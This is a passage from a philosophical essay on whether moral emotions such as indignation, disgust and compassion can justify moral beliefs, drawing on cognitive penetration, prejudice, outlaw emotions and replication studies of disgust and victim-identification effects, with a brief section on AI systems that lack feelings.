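Finding out how often people's indignation is right takes experiments, but some philosophers think that at least good people's emotions are reliable. Adam Pelser argues that part of being virtuous is feeling the right emotions towards the right things and to the right degree. If he is right and some people have some virtues, then some people's emotions are reliable.

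Carter replies that this would not give emotion the role of perception. You don't have to be virtuous to see that there is an apple on the table. If only virtuous people could learn about value from their emotions, most people would lack the foundations that the appeal to emotion was supposed to provide. Pelser's suggestion also gives the rest of us little practical help, because we would need to know a good deal about right and wrong before we could tell who was virtuous.

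Hutton, in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, agrees that hardly anyone has perfect emotions, but argues that people can form reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions if they notice signs that an emotion may be mistaken and hold off judging. Such signs include feeling embarrassed about getting angry, having a nagging doubt, or having woken up irritable for no reason. In Hutton's example, 80% of Amina's moral emotions are fitting, and she doesn't form a belief from an emotion she feels bad about. Out of 1,000 emotions, 800 are fitting and 200 are not. She feels bad about 160 of the unfitting ones (80%) and 40 of the fitting ones (5%). That leaves 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so 95% of her beliefs are true.

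This is a real improvement, but Hutton's numbers favor Amina more than they appear to. Her discomfort occurs with 80% of her unfitting emotions and only 5% of her fitting ones, so it is much better at separating the two than the indignation in the table is at separating right from wrong. Her starting point of 80% also matches the place where half of all acts are wrong. Where only 10% of acts are wrong, adding the same kind of discomfort leaves 76 true verdicts and 36 false ones. This raises the share of true verdicts from 31% to about 68%, but nearly a third of her accusations would still be false.

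The warning signs also come from the same person who has the emotions. If Huck Finn had treated his guilt as a warning against his sympathy for Jim, he would have ignored the better of his two feelings. Hutton accepts that the method fails for people whose moral outlook is thoroughly bad. He also recommends paying attention to how other people react, which helps if they do not share your mistakes.

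### Accurate emotions without skill

Carter doubts that reliability would be enough for justification, even if our emotions were reliable. In one example, Tim feels fear only when something is fearsome and admiration only when someone is admirable, and he always believes what his emotions suggest. Unknown to him, a kindly demon triggers each emotion at the right moment, and without the demon his emotions would mislead him. Carter thinks Tim's beliefs are reliably true but not justified, because their truth is not due to any ability of his.

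Carter then describes a second man, Tim\*, whose emotions are accurate without any help, but who would draw the wrong conclusions from them on his own. For example, he would feel fear in front of a fearsome animal and conclude that it was funny or disgusting. The demon makes him draw the right conclusion. His beliefs are also reliably true, but Carter thinks they are not justified either.

Each man lacks a skill that the other has. Tim lacks *generative emotional skill*, the ability to respond to values with the right emotions. Tim\* lacks *doxastic emotional skill*, the ability to form true beliefs from the right emotions. Carter proposes that an emotion gives you prima facie justification only when you use both skills. You must also be in a suitable condition and suitable surroundings to use them. A good driver may crash because she has taken a hallucinogen or the road is unusually slick,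 without having lost her skill. Similarly, someone in severe pain may fail to admire an admirable person without having lost the ability to do so.

If someone's emotions were always right, the doxastic skill would amount to believing whatever those emotions suggested, which hardly seems like a skill. Carter replies that an ability can be easy to use, and gives an example from the philosopher John Greco. A footballer who taps in a perfect pass deserves some credit for the goal, even though it was easy, but he deserves none if he was not paying attention and the ball bounced in off his head.

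The proposal explains why the trained prospector differs from the wishful one, and it does not require anyone to be fully virtuous. But Carter says only that there is no reason to think the two skills are rare. This is plausible for fear of dangerous animals, but for indignation it depends on evidence that Carter does not offer. The onlooker also can't tell just by feeling indignant whether she is using a skill. Carter accepts this, since on an externalist account you can be justified without knowing that you are. But it means she can't settle a disagreement with the parent by appealing to her skill.

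It is also hard to say when outside help takes away a person's credit. Parents and teachers shape children's emotions, but we don't usually think this makes the children like Tim. The difference seems to be that a child who has learned to recognise unfairness can keep doing so without her parents, whereas Tim needs the demon every time.

### What this means for a system that feels nothing

If a seeming is a kind of felt experience, an AI system that feels nothing has no emotional, perceptual or intellectual seemings. It therefore could not get justification in the way that emotional dogmatism describes. Its moral beliefs might still be justified in some other way, because Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, as stated above, is only that seemings are *enough* for some justification. To conclude that the system can have no justified moral beliefs, we would have to add that all justification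 ultimately comes from seemings. Someone might also say that a system has a seeming whenever it is disposed to treat something as true, whether or not it feels anything. The AI system could then have seemings, but this view abandons the idea that justification comes from what an experience is like.

If a system has beliefs at all, and its process for forming moral beliefs yields mostly true ones, a reliabilist has no obvious reason to require that it feel anything for those beliefs to be justified. But their justification would not come from emotion. Cowan's version of reliabilism about emotion still requires an experience produced by a reliable process, and a system without feelings would have no such experience.

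Carter's cases suggest that the system would also have to judge new cases well without people's help. If it learned from people and could then do this, it would be more like the child who has learned to recognise unfairness. It would be like Tim if people had to correct every moral verdict it gave, because its accuracy would then be due to them.

We would also have to test the system in surroundings like those where it will be used. Suppose its developers test it on 1,000 acts, half of them wrong, and it condemns 80% of the wrong acts and 20% of the innocent ones. In the test, 80% of its condemnations would be right. If people then used it where only 10% of acts were wrong, and it made errors at the same rates, more than two thirds of its condemnations would be false.

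## How prior beliefs and prejudice shape what emotions show

The calculations about indignation assumed that a person makes mistakes at the same rate whoever she is judging. This may be false if she already believes something bad about some of the people she judges. Her belief could affect what she feels about them, and those feelings could then seem to confirm it.

Philosophers first discussed this problem in connection with vision. Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, gives the example of Jill, who believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When Jill sees him, her belief makes him look angry to her. She thinks his expression independently confirms her belief, but she sees it as angry only because she already held that belief.

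Siegel compares this to a circle of gossip. Jill tells Jack a rumour, Jack forgets where he heard it, and then he tells it to Jill. It would be silly for Jill to treat his report as new evidence. Likewise, if Jack's angry look could justify Jill's belief that he is angry, an unjustified belief could become justified just by changing how things look to her.

### What counts as cognitive penetration

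Siegel calls this kind of influence *cognitive penetration*. It occurs when two people see the same thing in the same conditions and attend to the same parts of it, but their experiences differ in content because they have different beliefs, desires or moods.

The condition about attention excludes many ordinary influences. On a walk in the forest, a moth expert sees moths on the bark where you see none, because her knowledge draws her eyes to the moth-shaped patches. Similarly, someone who distrusts a father may notice only his frowns, which is a bias but not penetration in Siegel's sense.

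Emotions also depend on beliefs in a way that seems innocent. The onlooker at the ice cream stand is indignant partly because she believes the toddler dropped his ice cream by accident, and this belief is part of the cognitive base of her indignation. But Harrison quotes a definition of penetration from the philosopher Jona Vance that holds fixed only what reaches the person's senses, where she attends, and the condition of her sensory and emotional organs. The onlooker's belief would count as penetrating her indignation on this definition, which, as Harrison notes, makes penetrated emotions very common.

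For moral emotions, comparing people who also agree about what happened is more useful. Suppose two onlookers agree about the accident and the punishment, but only one is indignant, because she believes that men like this father are brutal. Her general belief has penetrated her indignation. This case is still hard to distinguish from one in which she first concludes that this particular father is brutal and becomes indignant for that reason. Her indignation would then have an ordinary cognitive base, though a badly supported one.

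Penetration can coexist with the encapsulation that keeps Fiona afraid of frogs she knows to be harmless, because a belief can start an emotion even if giving up the belief would not stop it. A person who has abandoned a prejudice may still feel the fear it used to cause.

### Vance's argument about fear

Vance argues that a belief can deprive an emotion of its power to justify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification* describes his example of a person with an unjustified belief about foreigners. The argument runs roughly as follows:

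1. She believes, without justification, that all foreigners are dangerous. When she meets some foreigners, this belief makes her afraid of them.
2. Her belief is a bad reason for her fear.
3. If someone has an emotion for a bad reason, that emotion cannot justify a belief about value.
4. So her fear cannot justify her in believing that these people are dangerous.

Her fear would be no better evidence if the second premise were false and the belief caused it without being her reason for it, just as drink can make Sam angry without being his reason. She would then fear these people whether or not they were dangerous.

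Vance contrasts her with a hiker who justifiably believes that snakes are dangerous and feels afraid when she sees one on the path. The hiker's fear can justify her in believing that the path is unsafe, but it does not seem to give her any new reason to believe that *snakes* are dangerous. Siegel makes a similar point with a case in which Jack has left Jill an angry note. Jill now has good reason to believe that he is angry, but her belief would make his face look angry whatever his expression was, so seeing him gives her no further reason to believe it. When a belief produces an emotion, the emotion should not count as extra support for that belief, even if the belief was already justified.

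Vance uses the fear example to argue that visual experiences can also lose their power to justify beliefs because of how they arose. The philosopher Nicholas Silins doubts that emotions and visual experiences are similar enough to support this argument, but his doubt does not affect the four steps about fear.

Cowan thinks this might help the perceptual theory answer the objection that emotions need reasons and perceptions do not. If the prospector's wish for gold counts against what he sees, some perceptions may also be open to rational criticism. Emotion and sight would then be more alike, though only because sight shares a weakness of emotion.

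### How contempt can seem to confirm a prejudice

Suppose Helen believes that parents from an immigrant community in her town neglect their children. At the playground, she sees a mother from that community looking at her phone while her son plays, and she feels contempt. If the mother had come from Helen's community, Helen would have assumed she was tired. Helen isn't aware of inferring anything from her prejudice. The mother simply strikes her as neglectful, and Helen takes this as one more sign that she was right about the immigrants.

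Her prejudice can mislead her badly even if it only affects how she feels about good parents. Suppose she watches 100 parents from each community, and 10 in each group neglect their children.

| | Helen's own community | The immigrant community |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectful parents for whom she feels contempt | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Attentive parents for whom she feels contempt | 9 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
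| Share of her contempt that is accurate | 8 of 17, or about 47% | 8 of 44, or about 18% |

Helen feels contempt for 44 immigrant parents but only 17 parents from her own community. If she trusts her contempt, she will conclude that immigrants are more than twice as likely to neglect their children, although the two groups behave equally well. Her contempt is also less accurate for immigrant parents than for parents from her own community. Hutton advises holding off judgment when an emotion feels wrong, but this would help Helen only if she felt uneasy about her contempt, and she may not.

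### Why the cause of an experience matters

These cases are hardest for phenomenal conservatism, which bases justification on how things seem. As with the two prospectors, it implies that Jill has the same justification for believing Jack is angry as a woman who has no prior belief about him and sees that he really is angry. It would also give Helen's contempt the same initial authority as a fair observer's.

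Phenomenal conservatives can reply that something *defeats* Jill's justification. But she may have no idea that her belief affects how Jack looks, and Siegel points out that she could even have forgotten the belief by the time she sees him. The fact that an experience fits our expectations isn't enough to defeat the justification it gives, either. You expect to find chairs in a classroom, and seeing them still justifies you in believing they are there.

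According to *Experience and Epistemic Structure*, Siegel therefore thinks that Jill's experience provides less justification than usual from the outset, rather than providing the usual amount and then losing it to a defeater.

Many internalists agree about Jill, but this is awkward for them because they usually say that the deceiving demon's victims have justified beliefs. If the strange causes of the victims' experiences do not matter, internalists need to explain why the cause of Jill's experience does. They could reasonably answer that the demon is outside his victims' minds, whereas Jill's belief is in hers, but this gives up the idea that how things seem is all that matters.

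Elijah Chudnoff gives another answer, also described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by applying the stricter principle about awareness to Jill. Her experience may make her aware of the shape of Jack's eyes and mouth but not of his anger, since anger is a state of mind and so is invisible. This would explain what is wrong with her belief, but it is little help to a perceptual theorist, because Brogaard and Chudnoff think emotions fail the same principle.

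Reliabilists can appeal directly to what causes an experience. Jack Lyons says Jill's belief is a problem because it makes her insensitive to the facts: she would see anger in Jack's face whether or not he was angry. Lyons also describes someone whose unjustified belief that there are snakes on the path makes her better at spotting them. He thinks this influence is good, despite its source. That seems right, because when she thinks she sees a snake, there usually is one. If so, a bad belief does not always spoil the experiences it influences, and Vance's third premise may be too strong.

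### Biased seeing and biased judgement

The philosophical argument needs only possible cases, but whether prejudice really changes people's experiences matters in practice. Silins's *Cognitive Penetration and the Epistemology of Perception* discusses a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Keith Payne. White American participants saw a Black or white man's face, then a picture of a gun or a tool, and had to press a key under time pressure to show which object they had seen. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Black man's face.

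In 2011 Payne and Dustin Stokes ran a similar experiment, which suggests that the bias affected participants' judgement rather than making the tools look like guns to them. Participants also reported whether they had *seen* the object, guessed, or "just known" what it was. The racial bias appeared again, but participants hardly ever made mistakes when they said they had seen the object. Those who mistook a tool for a gun after seeing a Black man's face almost always said that they had just known.

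Siegel cites a 2006 experiment that fits cognitive penetration better. Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji showed people a grey picture of a racially ambiguous face, labeled "white" or "black", and asked them to match the face to a shade of grey. People chose lighter shades when the label was "white". A shift of attention can't easily explain this, though the label might have influenced which shade people chose without changing how the face looked.

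These experiments tested what people saw or judged, not whether they felt fear or contempt. A participant could mistake a tool for a gun without being afraid, or become afraid only after making the mistake. To show that prejudice directly affects fear, researchers would have to find people who attend to the same things and agree about what a man is doing, but fear him to different degrees because of their beliefs about his race.

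It may not matter much for Helen's justification whether her prejudice acts on her contempt or on her judgement. Silins argues that the participants who mistook tools for guns had unjustified beliefs even if their vision was accurate, because those beliefs did not match what they had seen.

### When background beliefs help

Prior knowledge can make experience more informative. In Siegel's example, an X-ray may look different to a radiologist because of her training, so she can see a tumour that a novice would miss. Similarly, an experienced nurse may feel alarmed because a patient's breathing is slightly too fast, while a student nurse sees the same patient and feels nothing. If the experienced nurse just pays more attention to breathing, this isn't cognitive penetration in the strict sense, but her alarm may be just as informative.

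Siegel also gives the moral example of a reformed villain who sees a pickpocket at work on the subway. He would once have admired the thief's grace, but now he mainly feels disapproval, and he knows that this is because he has changed. That knowledge should not stop him from trusting his disapproval. But someone who has joined a cruel movement might also notice that his reactions have changed and think he has become a better person, so the change is reassuring only if it really was an improvement.

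Harrison concludes that cognitive penetration does not show that emotions are unreliable in general. It would show this only if most penetration were harmful, and it often seems helpful. For instance, knowing how hard a piece of music is to play can make you more likely to admire the performances that deserve it.

Harrison also describes a 2009 study by Seth Pollak and colleagues, who showed children faces that gradually took on an expression. Children who had suffered physical abuse recognised anger earlier than other children, from fewer visible signs. They were about as good as the others at recognising other emotions, and the researchers found no sign that they were simply more inclined to answer "angry". Someone like Jill would presumably have called many of the other faces angry too. Because the abused children had learned to see anger that was really there, Harrison thinks their fear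 of an angry face could justify them in believing they were in danger. However, the study did not measure whether they felt afraid.

### Outlaw emotions

Prejudice can also shape the beliefs of the people it harms. In 1989, the feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar used the term *outlaw emotions* for emotions "distinguished by their incompatibility with the dominant perceptions and values". She argued that the emotions of oppressed people are more likely to be appropriate than those of their oppressors, because oppressed people can more easily take a point of view that reveals what is wrong.

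*The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions* (Silva, 2021) gives the example of Raquel, who lives in a society that has no concept of sexual harassment. On a night out, a man she doesn't know squeezes part of her body and smiles at her. Some of her friends are excited and others are jealous. Raquel believes she should be flattered, and she partly is, but she also feels uneasy and angry. These feelings lead her to believe that what the man did was not OK.

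If prior beliefs can shape emotions, Raquel's anger seems to be better evidence than her feeling of being flattered. We would expect her to feel flattered given her other beliefs, so the feeling adds little support to them, but her anger goes against those beliefs and so can't simply reflect them.

Outlaw emotions can be wrong. Silva notes that they can also conflict with good values, as when someone who sincerely believes in equality feels contempt for a minority group, perhaps because of beliefs he used to hold. Even anger like Raquel's would be mistaken if the man were visually impaired and had touched her by accident.

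Raquel's case also raises a problem for the justification thesis. She already believes that the man's attention is desirable, and this seems to defeat the support from her anger. One reply is that an unjustified belief cannot defeat anything. Silva answers that this belief fits well with nearly everything else Raquel has learned, so it looks justified from her own point of view. We could call it unjustified only by appealing to something outside that point of view, such as the fact that her society gave her false beliefs about how men may treat women. This is another difficulty for an account based only on how things seem to a person.

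Brady's view that emotions make us look for reasons may seem to fit Raquel better, because her anger could lead her to question what she has learned. But Silva points out that she would have to look for those reasons using the same beliefs that mislead her. Jaggar observed that women who have such feelings in isolation may doubt their sanity, and that sharing the feelings can help them develop different values. Raquel might get further by talking to women who have felt the same anger than by reflecting alone.

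### Telling good influence from bad

Lyons's idea about sensitivity suggests a way to test whether prior beliefs have influenced an emotion well. If they have, the emotion should respond to the facts that matter, and only to those. We can check by imagining a change in one kind of fact at a time and asking whether the emotion would change too.

The nurse's alarm is probably a response to the patient's rapid breathing and not to his accent. She would be calm if he were breathing normally, and she would still be alarmed if he had a different accent but the same rapid breathing. Her alarm can therefore support her belief that this patient is in danger, but it gives her no new reason to believe that rapid breathing is generally a bad sign. For that, she needs to know what happened to other patients.

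Helen's contempt fails this test because she would not have felt it for a mother from her own community who looked at her phone in the same way. Helen might not realise this, since people can be wrong about how they would react. But researchers could check for the bias by showing similar people the same scene and changing only which community the mother seemed to belong to.

The test requires us to know which facts matter. Helen may well agree that a mother's community has nothing to do with whether looking at a phone is neglect, in which case her contempt fails by her own standards. Raquel and her friends agree on less. The test might show that Raquel is angry because the man touched her without her consent, and that she would not have been angry if she had consented. But her friends could accept this and still think she should be flattered, because they do not yet see why her consent matters.

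## How reliably emotions detect moral wrongness

Disagreements like the one between Raquel and her friends make it hard to find out how often emotions are right about wrongdoing. You can test a smoke alarm by comparing its alarms with fires. To test indignation the same way, you would need a list of acts that really are wrong, and there is no list that everyone agrees on. Anyone who tried to write one would probably rely partly on their own indignation.

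### Scoring emotions without an answer key

One substitute for such a list is a set of cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as torturing a child for fun. Something is wrong with a person who feels nothing about torture but is indignant when a stranger returns a lost wallet. However, testing emotions only on easy cases shows little about how reliable they are in hard ones. Agreement can also be mistaken, since nearly every white adult in Huck Finn's town would have said that helping Jim escape was wrong. And if people agree because they share a feeling, using their agreement to test that feeling is circular.

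Researchers can also test whether people's moral verdicts depend on features that no one thinks are morally relevant. If a bad smell in the room makes people condemn a shoplifter more harshly, their verdicts depend on something irrelevant, and we can know this without knowing how wrong shoplifting is. But passing this test doesn't show that someone's verdicts are reliable, because a person who condemned every act equally would also be unaffected by the smell.

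A third method is to check whether people respond alike to cases that do not differ in any way that matters. If someone gives conflicting verdicts on two such cases, at least one verdict is wrong. Suppose she judges 100 pairs of equivalent cases and contradicts herself on 30 of them. Then at least 30 of her 200 verdicts, or 15%, are wrong. In general, if she contradicts herself on a share *q* of the pairs, at least *q*/2 of her verdicts are wrong. Her real error rate could be much higher, because a bigot whose verdicts are consistently wrong would have a *q* of zero. People also disagree about which cases are equivalent.

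Most of the experiments below recorded people's verdicts or donations, and only some recorded their feelings. A wrong verdict may therefore come from the emotion or from what the person concluded from it.

### Disgust from an unrelated source

Most research on irrelevant influences on moral judgment concerns disgust. Experimenters can cause disgust without showing anyone a wrong act, whereas anger usually begins with something that looks like an offence. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing and judged an act more harshly when the story contained their word.

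The psychologist Simone Schnall and colleagues got similar results by other means in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). Different groups judged various acts while smelling a foul spray, sitting at a filthy desk, after writing about a disgusting experience, or after watching a film scene of a drug addict searching a filthy toilet. Disgust made verdicts harsher in all four experiments, though in the last three only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

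Large effects of this kind would count against the justification thesis. The participants' disgust was about a smell or a desk, and they apparently treated it as information about somebody's behaviour. In Carter's terms, they would lack the skill of forming true beliefs from their emotions. The onlooker at the ice cream stand would then have to wonder whether an overflowing bin nearby had contributed to her indignation.

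Disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgments only slightly harsher, if at all. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found that disgust made verdicts harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (*d* = 0.11). With an effect that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other participant only about 53% of the time. The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments were more likely to be published if they found an effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared (*d* = −0.01).

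Even 0.11 may overstate the effect of disgust. The toilet scene may make viewers disapprove of the addict, and a filthy desk may make people angry with the experimenter who sat them there. That disapproval or anger, rather than disgust, could explain their harsher verdicts.

Landy and Goodwin found a larger effect for disgusting tastes and smells, but the evidence for tastes came largely from one small experiment. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged six acts far more harshly than those who had water (*d* = 1.09). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 people (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). On a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3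 after the sweet drink. The sweet drink had the highest average but did not disgust people, so disgust cannot easily explain even the small difference between the bitter drink and water.

Disgust does not seem to make moral verdicts harsher, even among people who notice their bodily sensations. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports no such effect in two large samples, with 1,412 people in total, and sensitivity to the body made no difference.

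Some researchers still find an effect. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 students in China to judge the same six acts three times, with a bottle in front of them that smelled of strawberry, fish or nothing. The students condemned harmful acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fishy smell than with strawberry. But the smell did not affect their judgments of "impure" acts such as drinking urine, where some theories of disgust predict the largest effect. The study is small, and the difference could be due to the pleasant smell as much as the unpleasant one, so it adds little support for the earlier findings.

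These results indicate that unrelated feelings, such as disgust at a smell in the room, do little to distort moral verdicts. They do not show that emotions are accurate, because someone can ignore the smell and still be wrong about shoplifting. They also weaken the case that we learn about right and wrong by feeling, since Landy and Goodwin describe this research as arguably the best evidence that emotions influence moral verdicts at all. The verdicts may hardly change because people can tell which of their feelings are about the act, or because the verdicts never depended much on feelings.

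Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment that points towards the second explanation. Participants read about someone who could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than their levels of disgust and sympathy did.

### Disgust at the act itself

*On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* gives some reason to doubt that disgust is a better guide when the act itself causes it. Participants mostly attributed disgust to events that involved a risk of infection, including good acts, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. When the researchers separated this risk from immorality, the connection between disgust and immorality largely disappeared. Ratings of disgust and immorality were significantly correlated for 5.5% of participants, compared with the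 roughly 5% expected by chance at the researchers' threshold.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be stricter about morality. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. But Landy and Goodwin point out that being strict could instead make people more easily disgusted. Dog mess and body odour are often there because someone has broken a rule of hygiene, and strict people may notice such things more.

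Disgust at a person may also make us think worse of their character, as the title of *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* suggests. If so, disgust could lead us to misjudge someone who is merely ill or dirty.

### One victim or many

Eight sick children need more help than one does, so compassion that faded as the number rose would mislead us about how much is at stake. In *The "identified victim" effect*, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to the treatment of either one sick child or eight, and showed some of them pictures of the children. People gave considerably more to a single child when they saw a picture, but pictures made little difference to what they gave the group.

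Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, taught participants that people tend to give more to an identified victim than to "statistical" victims, whom they know only as a number. This made participants' giving more consistent, but only because they gave less to the identified victim. They gave no more to the statistical victims.

Later research suggests that identifying a victim has little or no effect on giving. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Hugh Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In 2024, Maier and colleagues tried to repeat the experiments by Small and colleagues and found that identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving (*η*p² = .000). FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this attempt as failed, and it is the only one recorded in the atlas's entry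 on the experiments, *Sympathy and callousness*.

Identifying a victim may still affect what people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which details about a child made people feel more without making them willing to give more. For the perceptual theory, the feeling matters more than the money. We see a tilted plate as round despite the angle, but our compassion seems to change when we see a child's picture, even though the picture doesn't change how sick the child is. A defender could reply that the picture helps you grasp how bad the illness is, and that your compassion was too weak before you saw it. That may be right, but then compassion would mislead us about most of the world's suffering, which we never see.

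The evidence that compassion fades as numbers grow is also mixed. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* describes a new test of a well-known 2011 experiment. The nearly 1,200 participants in the new test felt more compassion for eight children than for one, though the number of children explained only about 2% of the variation in how they felt. But one of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* did find fading compassion.

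Compassion may rise with the number of victims, but probably not by much. This is an error if the strength of compassion should match the size of the loss, as Tappolet's idea of analogue content suggests. But feelings can only get so strong, and it is not obvious that a good person would feel eight times as sad about eight deaths as about one. You can see that there are a lot of stars without seeing how many. Compassion might likewise make us aware that suffering matters, even if we have to count to know how much of it there is.

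### What people get angry about

The onlooker's feeling is closer to anger than to disgust or compassion. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, anger was also the emotion most closely associated with judging an act immoral. But people may get angry after deciding that an act is wrong, as Müller would expect, so this association does not show that anger *detects* immorality.

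Anger unrelated to the act being judged may also distort moral verdicts. Landy and Goodwin mention an experiment in which an irritating noise made people judge harmful and unfair acts more harshly, but not "impure" ones. This single result should not count for much, given how poorly the disgust experiments held up.

There is better evidence that people's moral views respond to harm. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) separately varied whether a health behaviour harmed other people and whether it was disgusting. Harm had a large effect on how much participants treated the behaviour as a moral matter (*η*² = .34), and disgust had almost none (*η*² = .002). If anger is our usual response to people who harm others, it should be a better guide to wrongdoing than disgust. However, the experiment did not measure anger.

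People also have to be right about the harm. Pratt and colleagues mention a nineteenth-century health guide by Dr Adam Clarke, who condemned masturbation because he thought it did more damage than plague, war or smallpox. A reader who believed him could have been sincerely indignant about something harmless. His indignation would have been the right response if the harm had been real.

A more awkward possibility is that anger responds mainly to harm to ourselves. In 2007, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues studied people's reactions to an unfair decision. Participants were angry when the decision hurt them or someone the researchers had encouraged them to empathize with. They felt little anger when it hurt anyone else, although they could see it was unfair.

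Helen Landmann and Ursula Hess got a more encouraging result in 2017. They gave people newspaper articles about strangers, varying whether someone had acted wrongly and how badly things turned out for the others. Readers' anger depended mainly on the wrongdoing, while their compassion depended more on the outcome.

People can be angry about wrongs to strangers, but they may need to care about the victim first. A lack of anger is therefore weak evidence that nothing wrong happened. If you read about an eviction in a distant city and feel nothing, you have learned very little about whether it was fair.

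### Greene and Singer on moral alarms

The philosophers Joshua Greene and Peter Singer argue that some of our moral reactions respond to morally irrelevant features, and that we should stop trusting these reactions. Their main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people approve of turning it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. But if the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, most people disapprove, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Greene, also a psychologist, found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas involved in emotion than cases like the side track.

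In a 2009 experiment, Greene and colleagues varied how the man falls. About 31% of people approved of pushing him by hand, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. This suggests the following argument:

1. Our alarm at the idea of killing the man depends heavily on whether the killer uses his own muscles.
2. It makes no moral difference whether the killer uses his own muscles.
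3. If a reaction depends heavily on something that makes no moral difference, it is a poor guide to whether an act is wrong.
4. So our alarm is a poor guide to whether it is wrong to kill the man.

Singer's 2005 paper *Ethics and Intuitions* offers an evolutionary explanation for the alarm. Our ancestors lived in small groups and could only hurt one another at close range, for example by hitting or pushing. Alarm at such acts would have been useful, but killing someone by flipping a switch was not yet possible. Singer thinks this history gives us no reason to consider pushing worse than flipping a switch, and that we should rely instead on the reasoned judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

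The philosopher Selim Berker objects that the second premise is a moral claim, which no brain scan can support. If we accept it because it feels right, we rely on the kind of evidence the argument is meant to cast doubt on. Greene reasonably answers that almost everyone accepts the premise once they consider it directly. For example, if a friend phoned you from the footbridge for advice, you would not ask whether he planned to use his hands or a switch.

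The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people who push others off bridges are nearly always murderers. A disposition to be alarmed by pushing therefore works well in ordinary life, as Adrian's fear of heights does. Greene largely accepts this, and compares moral emotions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for familiar scenes but badly for strange ones.

The argument therefore casts doubt on some emotional reactions to some cases. The experiments on irrelevant disgust suggest that smells and bitter drinks do not easily sway people's moral verdicts. If they did, the argument would cast doubt on emotion more broadly.

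### Railton on feelings that learn

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks the picture of emotions as crude alarms is out of date. His paper *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) draws on research into how the brain learns from rewards. On this view, feelings involve expectations about how things will go, and the brain adjusts them when events turn out better or worse than expected. After enough experience, a person's feelings can contain information that she could not put into words. A nurse's alarm at a patient's breathing would be an example.

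Railton also questions Greene's account of the footbridge case. He asked students about a version in which you beckon to a man, who steps towards you onto the track and stops the trolley with his body. Beckoning takes no force, but most of the students still thought it would be wrong. Railton suggests that people may be sensing what sort of person could do such a thing, and whether they could trust that person. The polls were informal, but they are some evidence that people respond to more than muscular force.

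Learning helps only if the feedback is good. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experts' intuitions deserve trust when their surroundings are regular enough to be predictable and they find out how their judgements turned out. Firefighters often work in these conditions, while stock pickers usually do not. Moral feelings get some feedback of this kind. If you are angry with a friend for missing your birthday and then learn that she was in hospital, you may be slower to get angry next time.

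However, much of the feedback on our moral feelings is other people's approval and disapproval, which teaches us to feel what they feel. Huck's guilt about helping Jim was well trained in this way, since everyone around him would have reinforced it. Affective learning is also only as good as the experience behind it, as Greene replied in 2017, and people have no experience with runaway trolleys.

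The experiments on disgust and compassion mostly record people's reactions at one moment, so they do not test Railton's view directly. A better test would follow people who are new to a job that involves moral judgement, such as family mediators. Half of them would later hear from both sides how each decision had worked out. If Railton is right, that group's anger and sympathy should become less sensitive to irrelevant features, such as which parent cried, and more sensitive to facts that both parents agree are important.

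### Which emotions to trust, and where

The tests suggest that different emotions have different faults, which supports Harrison's view that we should judge the reliability of narrow processes rather than of emotion as a whole.

Disgust is the least reliable sign of wrongdoing. It seems to respond mainly to possible contamination, so being disgusted by an act is weak evidence that it is wrong. Compassion is better at showing that someone's suffering matters, but it is a poor guide to how many people are suffering. It also doesn't show whether anyone has done wrong, since we feel it for people with cancer as well as for victims of assault.

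Indignation is the best candidate for an emotion that detects moral wrongness, because it seems to respond to harm and unfairness. It is most reliable when you know what happened, have nothing at stake and have seen many similar situations turn out well or badly. It is less reliable when you are the injured party, have only heard one side or are prejudiced against the person you are judging. Where wrongdoing is rare, even someone whose indignation is usually accurate can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones.

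This ranking gives no percentages. All three ways of testing emotions can reveal errors, but none can show that indignation is right more than half the time. A reliabilist therefore can't yet say that the onlooker's indignation justifies her belief, even though she is fairly well placed to judge. She saw the punishment herself, she has nothing to gain, and she probably knows what small children are like. But she didn't see what happened before the ice cream fell, and she will probably never find out whether she was right about the father.

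## Knowing moral value without emotion

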